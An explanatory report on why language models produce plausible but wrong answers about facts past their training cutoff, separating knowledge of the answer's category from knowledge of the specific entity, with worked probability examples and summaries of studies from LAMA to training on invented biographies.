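# Why language models guess about events after their training data ends

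## Training cutoffs, facts and categories of answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Without outside help, its knowledge of the world comes only from the text it was trained on, which stops at some date. When people ask about later events, the model often answers anyway.

In an invented example, the Harbour Cup is a football tournament for national teams, held every four years, and Spain has won it more often than any other team. A developer finishes gathering a model's training text in April 2026. In July, Norway beats Portugal in the final. In August, someone asks the model, which has no internet access, who won the 2026 final, and it replies that Spain beat France 2–1. The details are wrong, but the reply is the right kind of answer, since Spain is a national team that might well have won and 2–1 is an ordinary score for a final. The training text included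 many reports of earlier finals and none of this one, so the model could learn what kind of answer to give but not which team won.

### From tokens to answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The program picks one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps, in the notation of Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*:

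p(w) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, …, w₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens which really come next in the training text receive more probability. Nothing in the procedure keeps a separate list of facts. When the model reaches the place in its reply where the winner's name belongs, all it has is a spread of probabilities over possible names. Suppose that Spain gets 30 per cent, France 20, Portugal 12, Norway 3 and the remaining teams 30 between them, which leaves 5 per cent for everything that is not a national team. Norway's share then splits into two factors:

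P(Norway) = P(a national team) × P(Norway, given a national team) ≈ 0.95 × 0.032 ≈ 0.03

The first factor is close to one and the second is tiny. A program that always picks the most likely name will answer Spain every time, while one that draws names in proportion to their probability will answer Spain 30% of the time and Norway about 3% of the time. Norway would be correct, but the model would have no more information about the final than when it answered Spain.

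Developers train language models in two stages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes these as pretraining, in which a base model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text, and post-training, which refines the base model. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives the same outline for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with pretraining for language capabilities followed by substantial post-training to turn the model into an assistant. A base model continues text. It may well follow a bare quiz question with another quiz question, so researchers usually give it an unfinished sentence such as "The winner of the 2026 Harbour Cup was". A chat model, the product of both stages, treats the question as a request. In an experiment, a wrong team from a base model is therefore only a likely continuation, whereas a chat model could also have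 replied that it did not know.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually declare one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists April 30, 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave two dates, July 2025 for the end of the training data and January 2025 for the end of the model's most reliable knowledge. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that the effective cutoff can also differ from the declared one, often by a wide margin. Models reach the public some time after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, came out in May of that year, according to Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) in *LLMLagBench*. The gap between its cutoff and current events was therefore four months at release and has grown since.

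### The parts of a fact

Petroni and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). This report calls the object the "answer". The missing fact in the opening example is (2026 Harbour Cup, won-by, Norway). The 2022 final is a different subject, so it belongs to a different fact, which the model may have learned.

The category is the kind of thing that can answer the question, here a national football team. The entity is the member of the category that is the true answer, here Norway. Category knowledge means knowing which kind of answer fits and how common each member is as an answer, so that Spain is a better guess than Norway. Recall means that the model produces an answer because training stored the association between this subject and this answer. Whether an answer is recall therefore depends on where it came from. A model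 trained on the newspapers of July 2026 could recall "Norway", but the model in the example could give that answer only by luck.

The width of the category is partly a matter of choice. "A country", "a national football team" and "a team that entered the 2026 tournament" all fit the question, and a guess from a narrower category is more likely to be right. Any figure for how well a model guesses within a category depends on that choice.

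A question's wording indicates the category of answer even when the event is new, because similar wording appears in the training text. "Which team won the final" asks for a team, and the training text contains many sentences about winning finals that name a team. Only "2026 Harbour Cup" narrows the answer to Norway, and no sentence in the training text connects that name with a winner.

Real models show the same pattern. Petroni and colleagues tested BERT-large, an early model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. When the missing word was Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace, the model's five likeliest completions were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with probabilities of roughly 17, 17, 15, 9 and 8 per cent (taking the published figures as natural logarithms). These Italian cities received about two thirds of the probability, perhaps because the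 name looks Italian, but the model barely separated the correct answer, Florence, from Rome and Naples. For the footballer Dani Alves's club, its first choices were Santos, Porto and Sporting, and the recorded answer, Barcelona, was not in the first five. When the wording allows more than one category of answer, the model's completions can span several. Those for where or when *The Sharon Cuneta Show* "was created in" included Manila, the Philippines, February and December. Petroni and colleagues concluded that BERT-large generally predicts answers of the correct type even when the answers themselves are wrong, but they based this on randomly picked examples and gave no count.

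In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-large sentences with the subject removed, such as "[blank] was born in [blank]", and recorded which words it predicted for the second blank. The correlation between these predictions and those made with the subject in place exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the 41 relations tested, so including the subject often changed the overall pattern of answers rather little. The researchers also built a set of questions in which every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. The five most common true answers covered only 7.78 per cent of these questions on average, but the model's five most frequent predictions covered 52.18 per cent.

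Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing". I̶t is easy to read too much into that phrase.

The model still answered 16.47 per cent of the evenly balanced questions correctly, about ten times the 1.68 per cent that a program could reach by giving one fixed answer per relation. The subject named in the question therefore helped the model, either because it recalled the fact or because the name contained a clue.

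Names can offer such clues even when the thing they name is newer than the model. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected sentences about things that first appeared in 2020 and 2021, too late to be in the training data of the language model T5. They then measured T5's perplexity on hidden phrases in those sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each token, so lower is better. It rose from 19.43 to 26.69 when the real name was replaced by "the entity". A reader who has never heard of Hurricane Ida, one of the names in the collection, can still tell from the name that the sentence is about a storm. Onoe and colleagues caution that the replacement also changes the style of the sentence, which may account for part of the rise.

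### Unseen facts and rare ones

An unseen fact is one that no training text stated. The Harbour Cup result is unseen because it is too recent. A recent fact may concern a new subject, such as the storms and vaccines that Onoe and colleagues collected, or an old one, as when a famous person dies. Some recent facts are still predictable. Pęzik and colleagues had a model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports and then chose 1,713 by hand, throwing out those that anyone could answer in advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They admit that a few of the questions they kept can still be guessed.

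Other facts are missing from the training text because nobody wrote them down where developers collect text. This is probably true of most people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and in three attempts got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the true date is in autumn). The training text may or may not have contained the date, but each reply, like the one about Spain, was the right kind of answer and wrong. Birthdays are also a stricter test than sports results, because a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries, compared with once in sixteen for the winner of a sixteen-team tournament.

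A researcher can also test a model on an invented fact, such as one about a made-up person or tournament. This is the surest way to know that no training text stated the answer. However, the question has no true answer unless the researcher assigns one, and a model may treat an unfamiliar made-up name differently from a real one.

A model had a chance to store a fact that appeared once in its training text, unlike a fact that never appeared. Researchers need the training text to tell rare facts from unseen ones. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, and searched all of that data for exact matches of names. Its rare group consists of entities that occur exactly once, and its unseen group consists of events after 25 March 2025, the cutoff it set for the models. Exact matching misses mentions under other names, so some of the rare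 entities may have occurred more than once. *LMEnt* (2025) avoids part of this problem by linking each mention to the entity it refers to, whatever the wording. In its experiments, larger models learned more of the facts whose subject and answer occur together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for less frequent facts. A model can also get a rare fact wrong, though not an unseen one, because it has trouble retrieving what it stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies low popularity as one source of that trouble.

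### Answers from the parameters alone

A search tool can supply the missing fact by adding documents to the question, so that the model can copy Norway from a match report. Cao and colleagues tested an early form of this by adding a retrieved paragraph to each question. BERT-large's precision rose from 34.83 to 64.13 per cent when the paragraph contained the answer, but slipped from 25.37 to 23.26 per cent when it did not. Search therefore helps chiefly by supplying the answer itself, and an answer given with a good search result is little evidence of what the model stored in training. The subject here is what a model answers from its parameters alone, which Onoe and colleagues call parametric knowledge. Testers isolate it by withholding the search tool. Anthropic, for example, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up.

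The central question is how to tell whether a model recalled an answer or guessed it. Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known whenever the model predicted the right word, so lucky guesses counted as knowledge. On their largest collection of facts, BERT-large ranked the right answer first in 32.3 per cent of cases. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation would have counted as knowing 22.03 per cent of the facts. Later work, *FAITH* (2026), sorts replies both by whether the model knows the fact and by whether the reply is right, wrong or a refusal, so correct answers about facts the model doesn't know have their own class.

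*CLADE* (2026) shows how much of a model's score can come from lucky guessing. In one of its tests, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B had to pick the disease that a drug treats, or is otherwise linked to, from five candidates. All five were diseases, so knowing the category did not help. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name, the model picked correctly 25.1 per cent of the time. Random choice would be correct 20 per cent of the time, so the usual correction for guessing, (25.1 − 20) / (100 − 20), suggests that the model knew about 6 per cent of the facts. This estimate assumes that a model without the fact chooses evenly among the candidates. A model that favours common diseases may score above 20 per cent without knowing anything about the drug.

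## Measuring the category and the entity separately

An open question, unlike the drug test above, requires the model to choose the category of the answer as well as the specific entity. The model can name the wrong kind of thing, or the wrong member of the right kind. A tester who has the model's probabilities can measure these two errors separately.

### Splitting the probability

The two factors that made up Norway's probability exist for any question. With x for the question, a for the correct answer and C for its category, the general formula is:

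P(a | x) = P(C | x) × P(a | C, x)

Researchers usually work with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Certainty in the correct answer costs 0 nats, a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(a | x) = −ln P(C | x) − ln P(a | C, x)

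Here −ln P(C | x) is the category loss and −ln P(a | C, x) is the entity loss.

The following figures are invented. A model answers questions about the 2022 and 2026 finals of the Harbour Cup. Its training data contains many reports of the 2022 final but ends before the 2026 final was played.

| | 2026 final (unseen) | 2022 final (known) |
|---|---|---|
| P(a national team) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| P(the winner, given a national team) | 0.05 | 0.97 |
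| P(the winner) | 0.049 | 0.960 |
| Category loss, in nats | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity loss, in nats | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Total loss, in nats | 3.02 | 0.04 |

The totals differ by 2.98 nats, and the category loss accounts for only 0.01 of that. The model assigns nearly the same probability in both cases to a national team having won, so almost the whole gap comes from predicting which team it was.

An entity loss of 3.00 nats means that Norway's share of the probability was 0.05. The model may have spread the rest over thirty teams or put nine tenths of it on Spain, and the loss would be the same either way. A low entity loss does not prove that the model recalled the answer, because a clue in the question can also lead it to the right team.

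### Overlaps, aliases and long names

The formula predates the study of what language models know. *Classes for Fast Maximum Entropy Training* used it to speed up word prediction by first predicting the class of the next word, then the word within that class. With 10,000 words in classes of 100, prediction would in theory be 50 times faster. The formula holds in that case because every word belongs to exactly one class.

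An answer to a factual question can fit several categories. "Norway", for example, names a national team, a country and a member of NATO. A tester can still compare one category with everything else, because each answer either names a national team or doesn't. But a tester who wants separate shares for teams, countries and alliance members must assign each answer to only one category, or the shares may add up to more than 100%. Databases of facts don't settle which category to choose, because they typically attach several types to the same entity, as *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs* (2016) points out. One person can be both a president and a lawyer, for example.

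An entity can also have several names. Its probability is the sum over all of them, so a tester has to add the probability of "Czechia" to that of "the Czech Republic" before taking the logarithm. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Paris Métro station whose owner is either "RATP Group" or "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". A strict comparison of the two strings finds a mismatch. A looser comparison introduces other errors, because the wrong answer "Paris" resembles the long name more closely than "RATP Group" does. The paper also cites an earlier test on legal questions, in which Mistral-7B's score rose from 7.8 to 60.1 per cent once hand-written rules accepted variant wordings.

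Many names are several tokens long, and a tester has to score all of them, because the first token alone doesn't distinguish South Korea from South Africa. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found this problem in a widely used set of facts, which includes 91 people and the universities they attended. Of the 69 different universities, 29 have names that begin with "University", and the model OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people. The standard scoring checks only the first token, so it would credit the model with knowing where someone studied when it may have known only that the answer was a university. In the same set, 61 per cent of the answers to "who is this person's mother" also share a first token with another answer.

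### LAMA and WIKI-UNI

Cao and colleagues applied the split to factual questions in 2021. They avoided the problem of long names by keeping only answers that are a single token in BERT-large's vocabulary, so their results don't cover longer answers.

They used two collections of questions. Petroni and colleagues had built the first, LAMA, and the part used here holds about 34,000 facts from 41 relations, such as place of birth or employer. On average, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48.03 per cent of its questions. The second, WIKI-UNI, is the evenly balanced collection described earlier and holds about 70,000 facts. To build it, Cao and colleagues sampled 50,000 facts per relation from Wikidata, a public database, and counted how often each usable answer occurred. They then deleted every answer that occurred less often than the median, and removed facts for the others until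 each occurred the median number of times. If the median for place of birth were 40, each city left in the set, such as London, would appear 40 times.

BERT-large answered 30.36 per cent of the questions correctly on LAMA, nearly twice its 16.47 per cent on WIKI-UNI. The true answers in the two collections have very different distributions, yet the model's predictions hardly changed. The five answers it gave most often covered 57.93 per cent of the questions on LAMA, only slightly more than on WIKI-UNI, and the two sets of predictions correlated above 0.8 in more than half of the relations. Part of the higher score on LAMA therefore arose because the answers the model gives most often happen to be common in LAMA.

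Cao and colleagues measured that match using prompt-only predictions, which the model makes with the subject removed. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between these predictions and LAMA's true answers. Hand-written prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36 per cent, while prompts found by an automatic search had a lower divergence of 10.27 and a higher precision of 40.36 per cent. On questions about where a person worked, the sentence "x used to work in y" produced the right answer 11.01 per cent of the time, and "x was born in y" produced it 40.25 per cent of the time. That improvement is hard to explain by better access to stored facts, because the second sentence is about birthplace. Some people do work where they were born, but the divergence also dropped from 19.07 to 2.21, so the birth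 sentence probably did better mostly because it led the model to predict the right sort of cities.

### Finding a category for each relation

To check the category on its own, Cao and colleagues first had to determine which category of answer each relation requires. They used Wikidata, which records that Chicago is a big city, that a big city is a kind of city, and so on up to very general types. For each relation, they collected all the true answers in LAMA and every type above them, then chose the narrowest type that covered more than 80 per cent of the answers. This gave "city" for place of birth and "business" for employer.

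Category precision is the percentage of predictions that belong to the same category as the correct answer, even if they are wrong. It was 68 per cent for BERT-large and 51 per cent for RoBERTa-large, a similar model with a lower score on LAMA (23.65 per cent). Out of a hundred questions, BERT-large answered about 30 correctly, named the wrong member of the right category about 38 times, and gave an answer outside that category about 32 times.

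The formula for probabilities also works for these counts, so dividing the percentage of correct answers by category precision gives the success rate once the category is right. That rate is about 45 per cent for BERT-large and 46 per cent for RoBERTa-large. These figures are rough because the two models had slightly different questions and the averages may weight relations differently. Still, they suggest that RoBERTa-large was no worse at picking the right city from among cities, and that it lost points by answering with things that were not cities.

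### What ten solved examples changed

In their next test, Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples in front of each question. Before a sentence about Steve Jobs's birthplace, the model might see "Obama was born in Hawaii". None of the examples contained the correct answer.

Precision on LAMA rose from 30.36 to 36.23 per cent. With the examples, 11.81 per cent of the answers changed from wrong to right and 5.94 per cent changed from right to wrong. To find out why, Cao and colleagues introduced the within-category rank. They deleted every candidate outside the category from the model's ranking and recorded the correct answer's position among the rest. If BERT-large ranks "the", "Paris", "1955" and "Florence" in that order and the answer is Florence, the overall rank is four and the within-category rank is two.

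With the examples in place, the correct answer's rank within its category improved for 33.05 per cent of the questions, stayed the same for 35.47 per cent and got worse for 31.47 per cent. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank, rose from 0.491 to 0.494. The examples therefore changed the correct answer's rank in nearly two thirds of the questions but, on balance, barely moved it towards the top. The score of 0.49 is also less impressive than it looks, because LAMA's answers are so unevenly distributed that a model ranking cities only by how often they occur as answers, as in the no-knowledge baseline, would get a good part of it.

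The two kinds of precision are loosely connected, as the individual relations show. The table gives changes in percentage points for BERT-large after the ten examples.

| Relation | Category | Category precision | Answer precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | business | +99.22 | +12.01 |
| Country of citizenship | sovereign state | +84.16 | +43.37 |
| Place of death | city | +16.37 | +1.26 |
| Place of birth | city | +4.34 | −6.25 |
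| Member of | organization | +16.45 | −14.67 |

For employers, the model named a business less than 1 per cent of the time before it saw the examples and more than 99 per cent of the time afterwards, but only about one answer in eight was the right business. For places of birth, it named a city more often after seeing the examples, but named the correct city less often. With RoBERTa-large, category precision for places of birth rose by 41.02 points, while answer precision fell by 0.13 points.

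The citizenship figures need some caution. Without examples, the hand-written sentence "x is y citizen" never produced a correct answer. This is probably due more to English grammar than to ignorance, since "French" fits the sentence but LAMA's answer is "France". Ten examples ending in country names would fix this. A jump in category precision can therefore mean that the model has learned which form of answer is expected, even though it already knew the category.

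Cao and colleagues conclude that examples help the model recognise the category but do little to help it choose the entity. Their evidence supports this for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which are small by current standards and fill in blanks instead of writing text. Cao and colleagues left generative models to future work.

### How wide should the category be?

An invented example shows how much the width of the category matters. A model has to name the host city of a conference held after its cutoff. The true answer is Lisbon, and the model gives it a probability of 0.06. The category could be cities, European cities or capitals, since Lisbon is all three.

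| Category | P(category) | P(Lisbon, given the category) | Category loss | Entity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.96 | 0.063 | 0.04 | 2.77 |
| European city | 0.72 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 2.48 |
| Capital | 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

The model and its total loss of 2.81 nats are the same in each row. With "city" as the category, the model seems to predict the category almost perfectly, while with "capital", about a quarter of the loss comes from the category. Lisbon's rank within the category also changes, because a narrower category has fewer entries that could rank above it. A tester who chose the category after seeing the answer could keep narrowing it, for example to capitals on the Atlantic, until almost no entity loss was left.

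The tester therefore has to choose the category in advance and have a reason for the choice, which the wording of the question can provide. "Which city" gives "city", and "European city" is fair only if the question mentions Europe. When categories nest inside one another, the tester can also report the loss at each step. *Classes for Fast Maximum Entropy Training* describes such a chain for words, from noun to weekday to Tuesday. For Lisbon, the loss would be 0.04 nats for being a city, a further 0.29 for being in Europe and 2.48 for being Lisbon. Whether the 0.29 belongs to category knowledge is debatable. If the conference's name hints at Europe, a model can infer the continent without having read anything about this event.

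The 80 per cent rule has the advantage of choosing the category without relying on the tester's judgement, but some of its results are odd. For official languages it gave "Nostratic languages", a disputed grouping of several large language families. For "part of" it gave "object", which excludes so little that a high category precision there is nearly meaningless. For "position held" it gave "religious servant", because LAMA's examples are bishops and the like. The rule also requires only 80 per cent coverage, so up to a fifth of the true answers can lie outside the category. The formula does not apply to questions with those answers, because it assumes that the answer belongs to C.

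Systems trained to predict the category from the question have the same problem. *Semantic Answer Type Prediction using BERT* (2021) describes a question for which the answer key listed "publication" and the system predicted "written work" and "periodical". The scoring counted the missing label as an error, although both predicted types were relevant.

### Scores that hide category knowledge

Most tests of factual knowledge don't report the two kinds of precision separately. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a point only if it matches the expected string. If another country won the 2026 Harbour Cup, a model that answers "Spain" scores zero, and so does one that answers "a bicycle". A model could therefore learn to give the right category of answer every time without improving its score.

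Multiple choice hides category knowledge for the opposite reason, because the options supply the category. *BEAR* (2024), a test for both generative and fill-in-the-blank models, turns each option into a full sentence. For the capital of Uganda, the options are Kampala, Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan, and the model scores "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and its three rivals. The test then ranks the sentences by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. This takes care of names with several tokens. It also comes close to measuring the within-category share, which follows from the log-likelihoods ℓ of the sentences if the options cover the whole category:

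P(aᵢ | C, x) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

P(C | x) drops out, so a model that would never have named a capital unprompted can still rank Kampala first. *BEAR* is still used for questions where this doesn't matter. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) used it to relate a model's recall to how often a fact occurs in the training data, and *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) drew on it to study whether models' confidence matches their accuracy.

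Some recent papers sort wrong answers by type, which partly shows whether a model got the category right. *FactNet* (2026) tested language models on questions without giving them documents to consult. Among the wrong answers, 34 per cent confused related entities, 28 per cent gave the wrong date (a date of death for a date of birth, for example) and 24 per cent gave a wrong number in the correct unit. Most of these errors look like the right kind of answer, but *FactNet* did not check the category directly, and two entities with similar names can belong to different categories. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examined 124 questions that all eight of its models failed, and labelled only 8.1 per cent of them "Correct semantic type, wrong instance". This does not contradict *FactNet*, because answers under the other labels may also have been of the right type. More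 than half of the questions were labelled "knowledge gap", which describes the cause of an error, and a model that lacks an obscure fact may still name the right kind of thing. Another quarter were labelled as numerical reasoning, mainly dates and quantities, where a model can give the wrong year but still correctly answer with a year.

### Tests on generative models

Little published work appears to measure the category and the entity separately in current generative models. The closest is an experiment by El Hamdani and colleagues, who wanted to show that models contain more knowledge than their free answers reveal. They wrote 19,137 questions about people, places and works that have a Wikipedia page, and had models answer under three conditions. In the first, a model could write anything. In the other two, a program allowed only tokens that continue a name on a list, so the answer had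 to be a listed name. One list held 3.6 million entities of all kinds, and the other held only those that occur as answers to the relation in question, such as all broadcasters or all building materials.

They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model gave. Many questions have more than one correct answer.

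| Model | Free answer | Any listed entity | Answers to this relation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

Switching from the long list to the short one supplies the category, which raised the larger model's score by 10.2 points and the smaller model's by 3.9. The larger model still reached only 46.0, so many of its errors came from choosing the wrong entity within the right category.

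These gains do not measure category errors alone, because the short list also removes unwanted spellings and makes any guess more likely to be right. On a second, more specialised set of questions, the short list raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score for singers' voice types from zero to 45.3 per cent. El Hamdani and colleagues interpret such gains as hidden knowledge, but there are only a handful of common voice types, and a singer's first name often narrows them further. In another case, the model gave Punjabi as the language of a television series when its answer was unrestricted, and the correct answer, Hindi, when it was restricted to the list. Both are languages, so the list changed the entity rather than the category, perhaps only because of how it spelled the names. The program also works token by token and can select "South" before it has compared South Korea with South Africa,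 so its choice is not necessarily the entity with the highest within-category probability.

Some tests of newer models measure only whether the model identifies the right entity. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, each designed around a correct entity and a specific wrong one. GPT-5.2 answered 88.6 per cent correctly, with 92.8 per cent for athletes and 82.6 per cent for buildings. A strong model can evidently tell similar entities apart when the training text describes both. The result does not measure the category separately, and the questions are not about events after the cutoff.

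Chat models, unlike BERT-large, can refuse to answer. Replies such as "I don't know" lower P(C | x) even when the model has learned that the winner is a national team. A tester can correct for this by counting refusals separately and calculating category precision from the remaining replies. El Hamdani and colleagues note that users of a model behind a commercial interface cannot restrict it to a list, because that requires control over each step of its output. The researchers also tried writing the list into the question, which worked about as well for Llama-3.1-8B (32.5 against 33.0) but lowered the score of the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B from 8.0 to 4.3. Alternatively, a tester can ask the same question many times and count the replies. In 200 replies, an answer with a probability of 0.03 should appear about six times, which is enough for a rough estimate, but one with a probability of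 0.001 will probably not appear.

### Category learning in LECAT

One recent study has category learning as its stated subject but uses the word differently. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models connect a category with a typical feature, as in "airplanes are fast". The category here is what the sentence is about, whereas in the Harbour Cup question it is the kind of thing that can fill the blank. Their measure compares the log-probability of the expected word with that of the model's most likely word:

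G = ln P(expected word) − ln P(most likely word)

G is zero when the expected word is the model's first choice and negative otherwise. Mun and colleagues calculated it for 199 category-feature pairs in two families of models with public training data, Pythia and OLMo 3. They also checked whether G changed as expected when they altered the sentence. For instance, red airplanes should be about as fast as airplanes in general, but airplanes with broken engines should be slower.

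Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details but worse at using relevant ones. The smallest Pythia model passed the "red airplanes" comparison for 71.4 per cent of the pairs, and two of the larger models passed it for 95.5 per cent. When a detail should have strengthened the feature, as strong engines should for speed, the pass rate fell from 81.9 per cent for the smallest model to about 50 per cent, or chance level, for the largest.

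Mun and colleagues also trained a small model of 68 million parameters from scratch on children's stories, to which they had added sentences about invented categories such as "pezzdens", which are fast. When the added sentences only repeated plain statements of the association, the model kept it despite irrelevant details 90 per cent of the time but responded to strengthening details only 3 per cent of the time. A mixture of statements, examples, exceptions and contexts gave the best overall result, but a modest one, at 51 per cent of comparisons.

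The "red airplanes" result bears indirectly on unseen events. A model that extends "fast" to an airplane it has never read about can plausibly extend "won by a national team" to a final it has never read about. Mun and colleagues contrast this sort of inference with isolated facts, such as the opening date of the Louvre. But G cannot be split into a category loss and an entity loss, because the expected word in their tests is always a feature, like "fast" or "yellow", rather than a particular team or city.

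## How training teaches the category before the fact

A model trained on reports of earlier Harbour Cup finals learns to answer with a national team, but it doesn't learn which team won in 2026. Birthdays are a clearer example. A model can learn from a few thousand biographies that a date follows "was born on" and that days run from 1 to 31. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so the model can recall it only if the training text states it.

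A model also gets far more practice with a category than with any single fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models on biographies of invented people, by default 64,000 of them, each born in one of 800 cities. After training on 64,000 biographies, a model has seen each city as a birthplace about 80 times, but a given person's birthplace only about once.

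### Invented biographies

Zucchet and colleagues invented the people to control how often each fact occurred and to rule out other ways of working out the answer. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major subject, employer and current city. A program drew these at random, so knowing someone's university doesn't help predict their employer.

A biography consists of six sentences in random order, one for each attribute. The researchers prepared 25 sentence templates per attribute, such as "[name] is a native of [city]". For each person, they used 20 templates in training and the other five for testing, and the split varied from person to person. For example, the phrase "is a native of" might appear in thousands of training biographies but never about James Frida Zhu, one of the invented people, until the test. The model therefore cannot pass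 by repeating a memorised sentence. Every sentence also gives the name and the type of attribute before the value, so the researchers could test recall by having the model predict the value, without first turning it into a chat model.

Most of the experiments used an 8-layer transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. It had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The model read 128 biographies at each of 16,000 training steps, or about 32 biographies per person. Zucchet and colleagues tracked the attribute loss, which is the loss summed over the tokens of each value and averaged over the six attributes. They also tracked attribute accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so a model that began every answer with "University" and then guessed would barely raise its accuracy.

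### The no-knowledge baseline

A falling loss does not by itself show that a model has learned about individuals, because learning the category lowers the loss too. Zucchet and colleagues therefore compared it with the no-knowledge baseline, the best average loss open to a model that knows how often each answer occurs but nothing about the individual subject. This equals the entropy of the answer distribution:

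H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of questions whose correct answer is i. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is about 0.69 nats.

Suppose only four teams ever win a certain tournament. Spain wins half the time, France a quarter, and Portugal and Norway an eighth each. A model that knows nothing about a particular final gets the lowest average loss by giving each team a probability equal to how often it wins. The table compares this with a model that puts 0.9 on Spain and splits the rest equally among the other three.

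| Winner | Frequency | Loss in bits, probabilities equal to frequencies | Loss in bits, 0.9 on Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| France | 1/4 | 2.00 | 4.91 |
| Portugal | 1/8 | 3.00 | 4.91 |
| Norway | 1/8 | 3.00 | 4.91 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 1.75 | 2.53 |

Both models rank Spain first, so both have 50% accuracy if they always give their most likely answer. But the second model's loss is 0.78 bits higher. That loss is even worse than the 2 bits the model would get by giving all four teams the same probability.

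In the biographies, all the values of an attribute are equally likely, so the entropy is the logarithm of the number of values. There are 800 cities (for both birthplace and current city), 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and roughly 74,000 dates, including impossible ones such as 31 February. The average entropy is about 6.8 nats per attribute. A model with a lower loss than this must have learned something about particular people, since no attribute can be inferred from a person's name or other attributes.

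### Three phases

The attribute loss in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, it dropped to the no-knowledge baseline. By then the model had learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are, but it made nearly the same predictions for everyone. In the second, the loss stayed at the baseline and accuracy stayed near zero, although training continued on new biographies. In the third, the loss fell below the baseline and accuracy rose as the model learned which values belonged to which people.

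At the plateau in the middle, the model knows what kind of answer is needed but can't recall the answer itself. A model with no information about individuals can't get its average entity loss below the entropy of the answers. If its total loss equals that entropy, its category loss must be about zero, so it is putting nearly all its probability on values of the right kind.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, the batch size and the number of people, and when they used larger models of 163 and 400 million parameters. It also appeared when they replaced attention, described below, with a different mechanism. The main result is an average over five training runs. Zucchet and colleagues ran most of the other experiments only once, which they justify by the small differences between those five runs.

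### Why the plateau lasts

As the population increased from 4,000 to 256,000 people across experiments, the plateau grew almost in proportion. Zucchet and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. One biography of James Frida Zhu doesn't show whether "Shanghai" belongs to this name or is just a random city. Evidence for the link comes only when a second biography of the same person gives the same city. At 128 biographies per step, a given person comes up about once in 500 steps in a population of 64,000 and once in 1,000 steps in a population of 128,000, so doubling the population doubles the wait for repetitions.

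They also consider an explanation from optimisation, in which the parameters reach a region where the loss is nearly flat, so small adjustments bring little improvement. They take the almost linear growth as support for the statistical explanation, but both explanations could be true.

Mentioning a few people frequently shortened the plateau, as we would expect if repetition ends it. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^−α, so α = 0 means equal frequencies and a higher α means more uneven ones. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, but the model then took longer to learn about people who rarely appeared in the training data.

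Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards avoided much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way was 94.92 per cent accurate. A comparison model trained on only about 83,000 people was 97.72 per cent accurate for them, equivalent to 63.26 per cent of the full population. What the first model learned from its small starting group evidently helped it with people outside that group, even though their facts were unrelated. It probably learned a general skill of using the name to find the answer.

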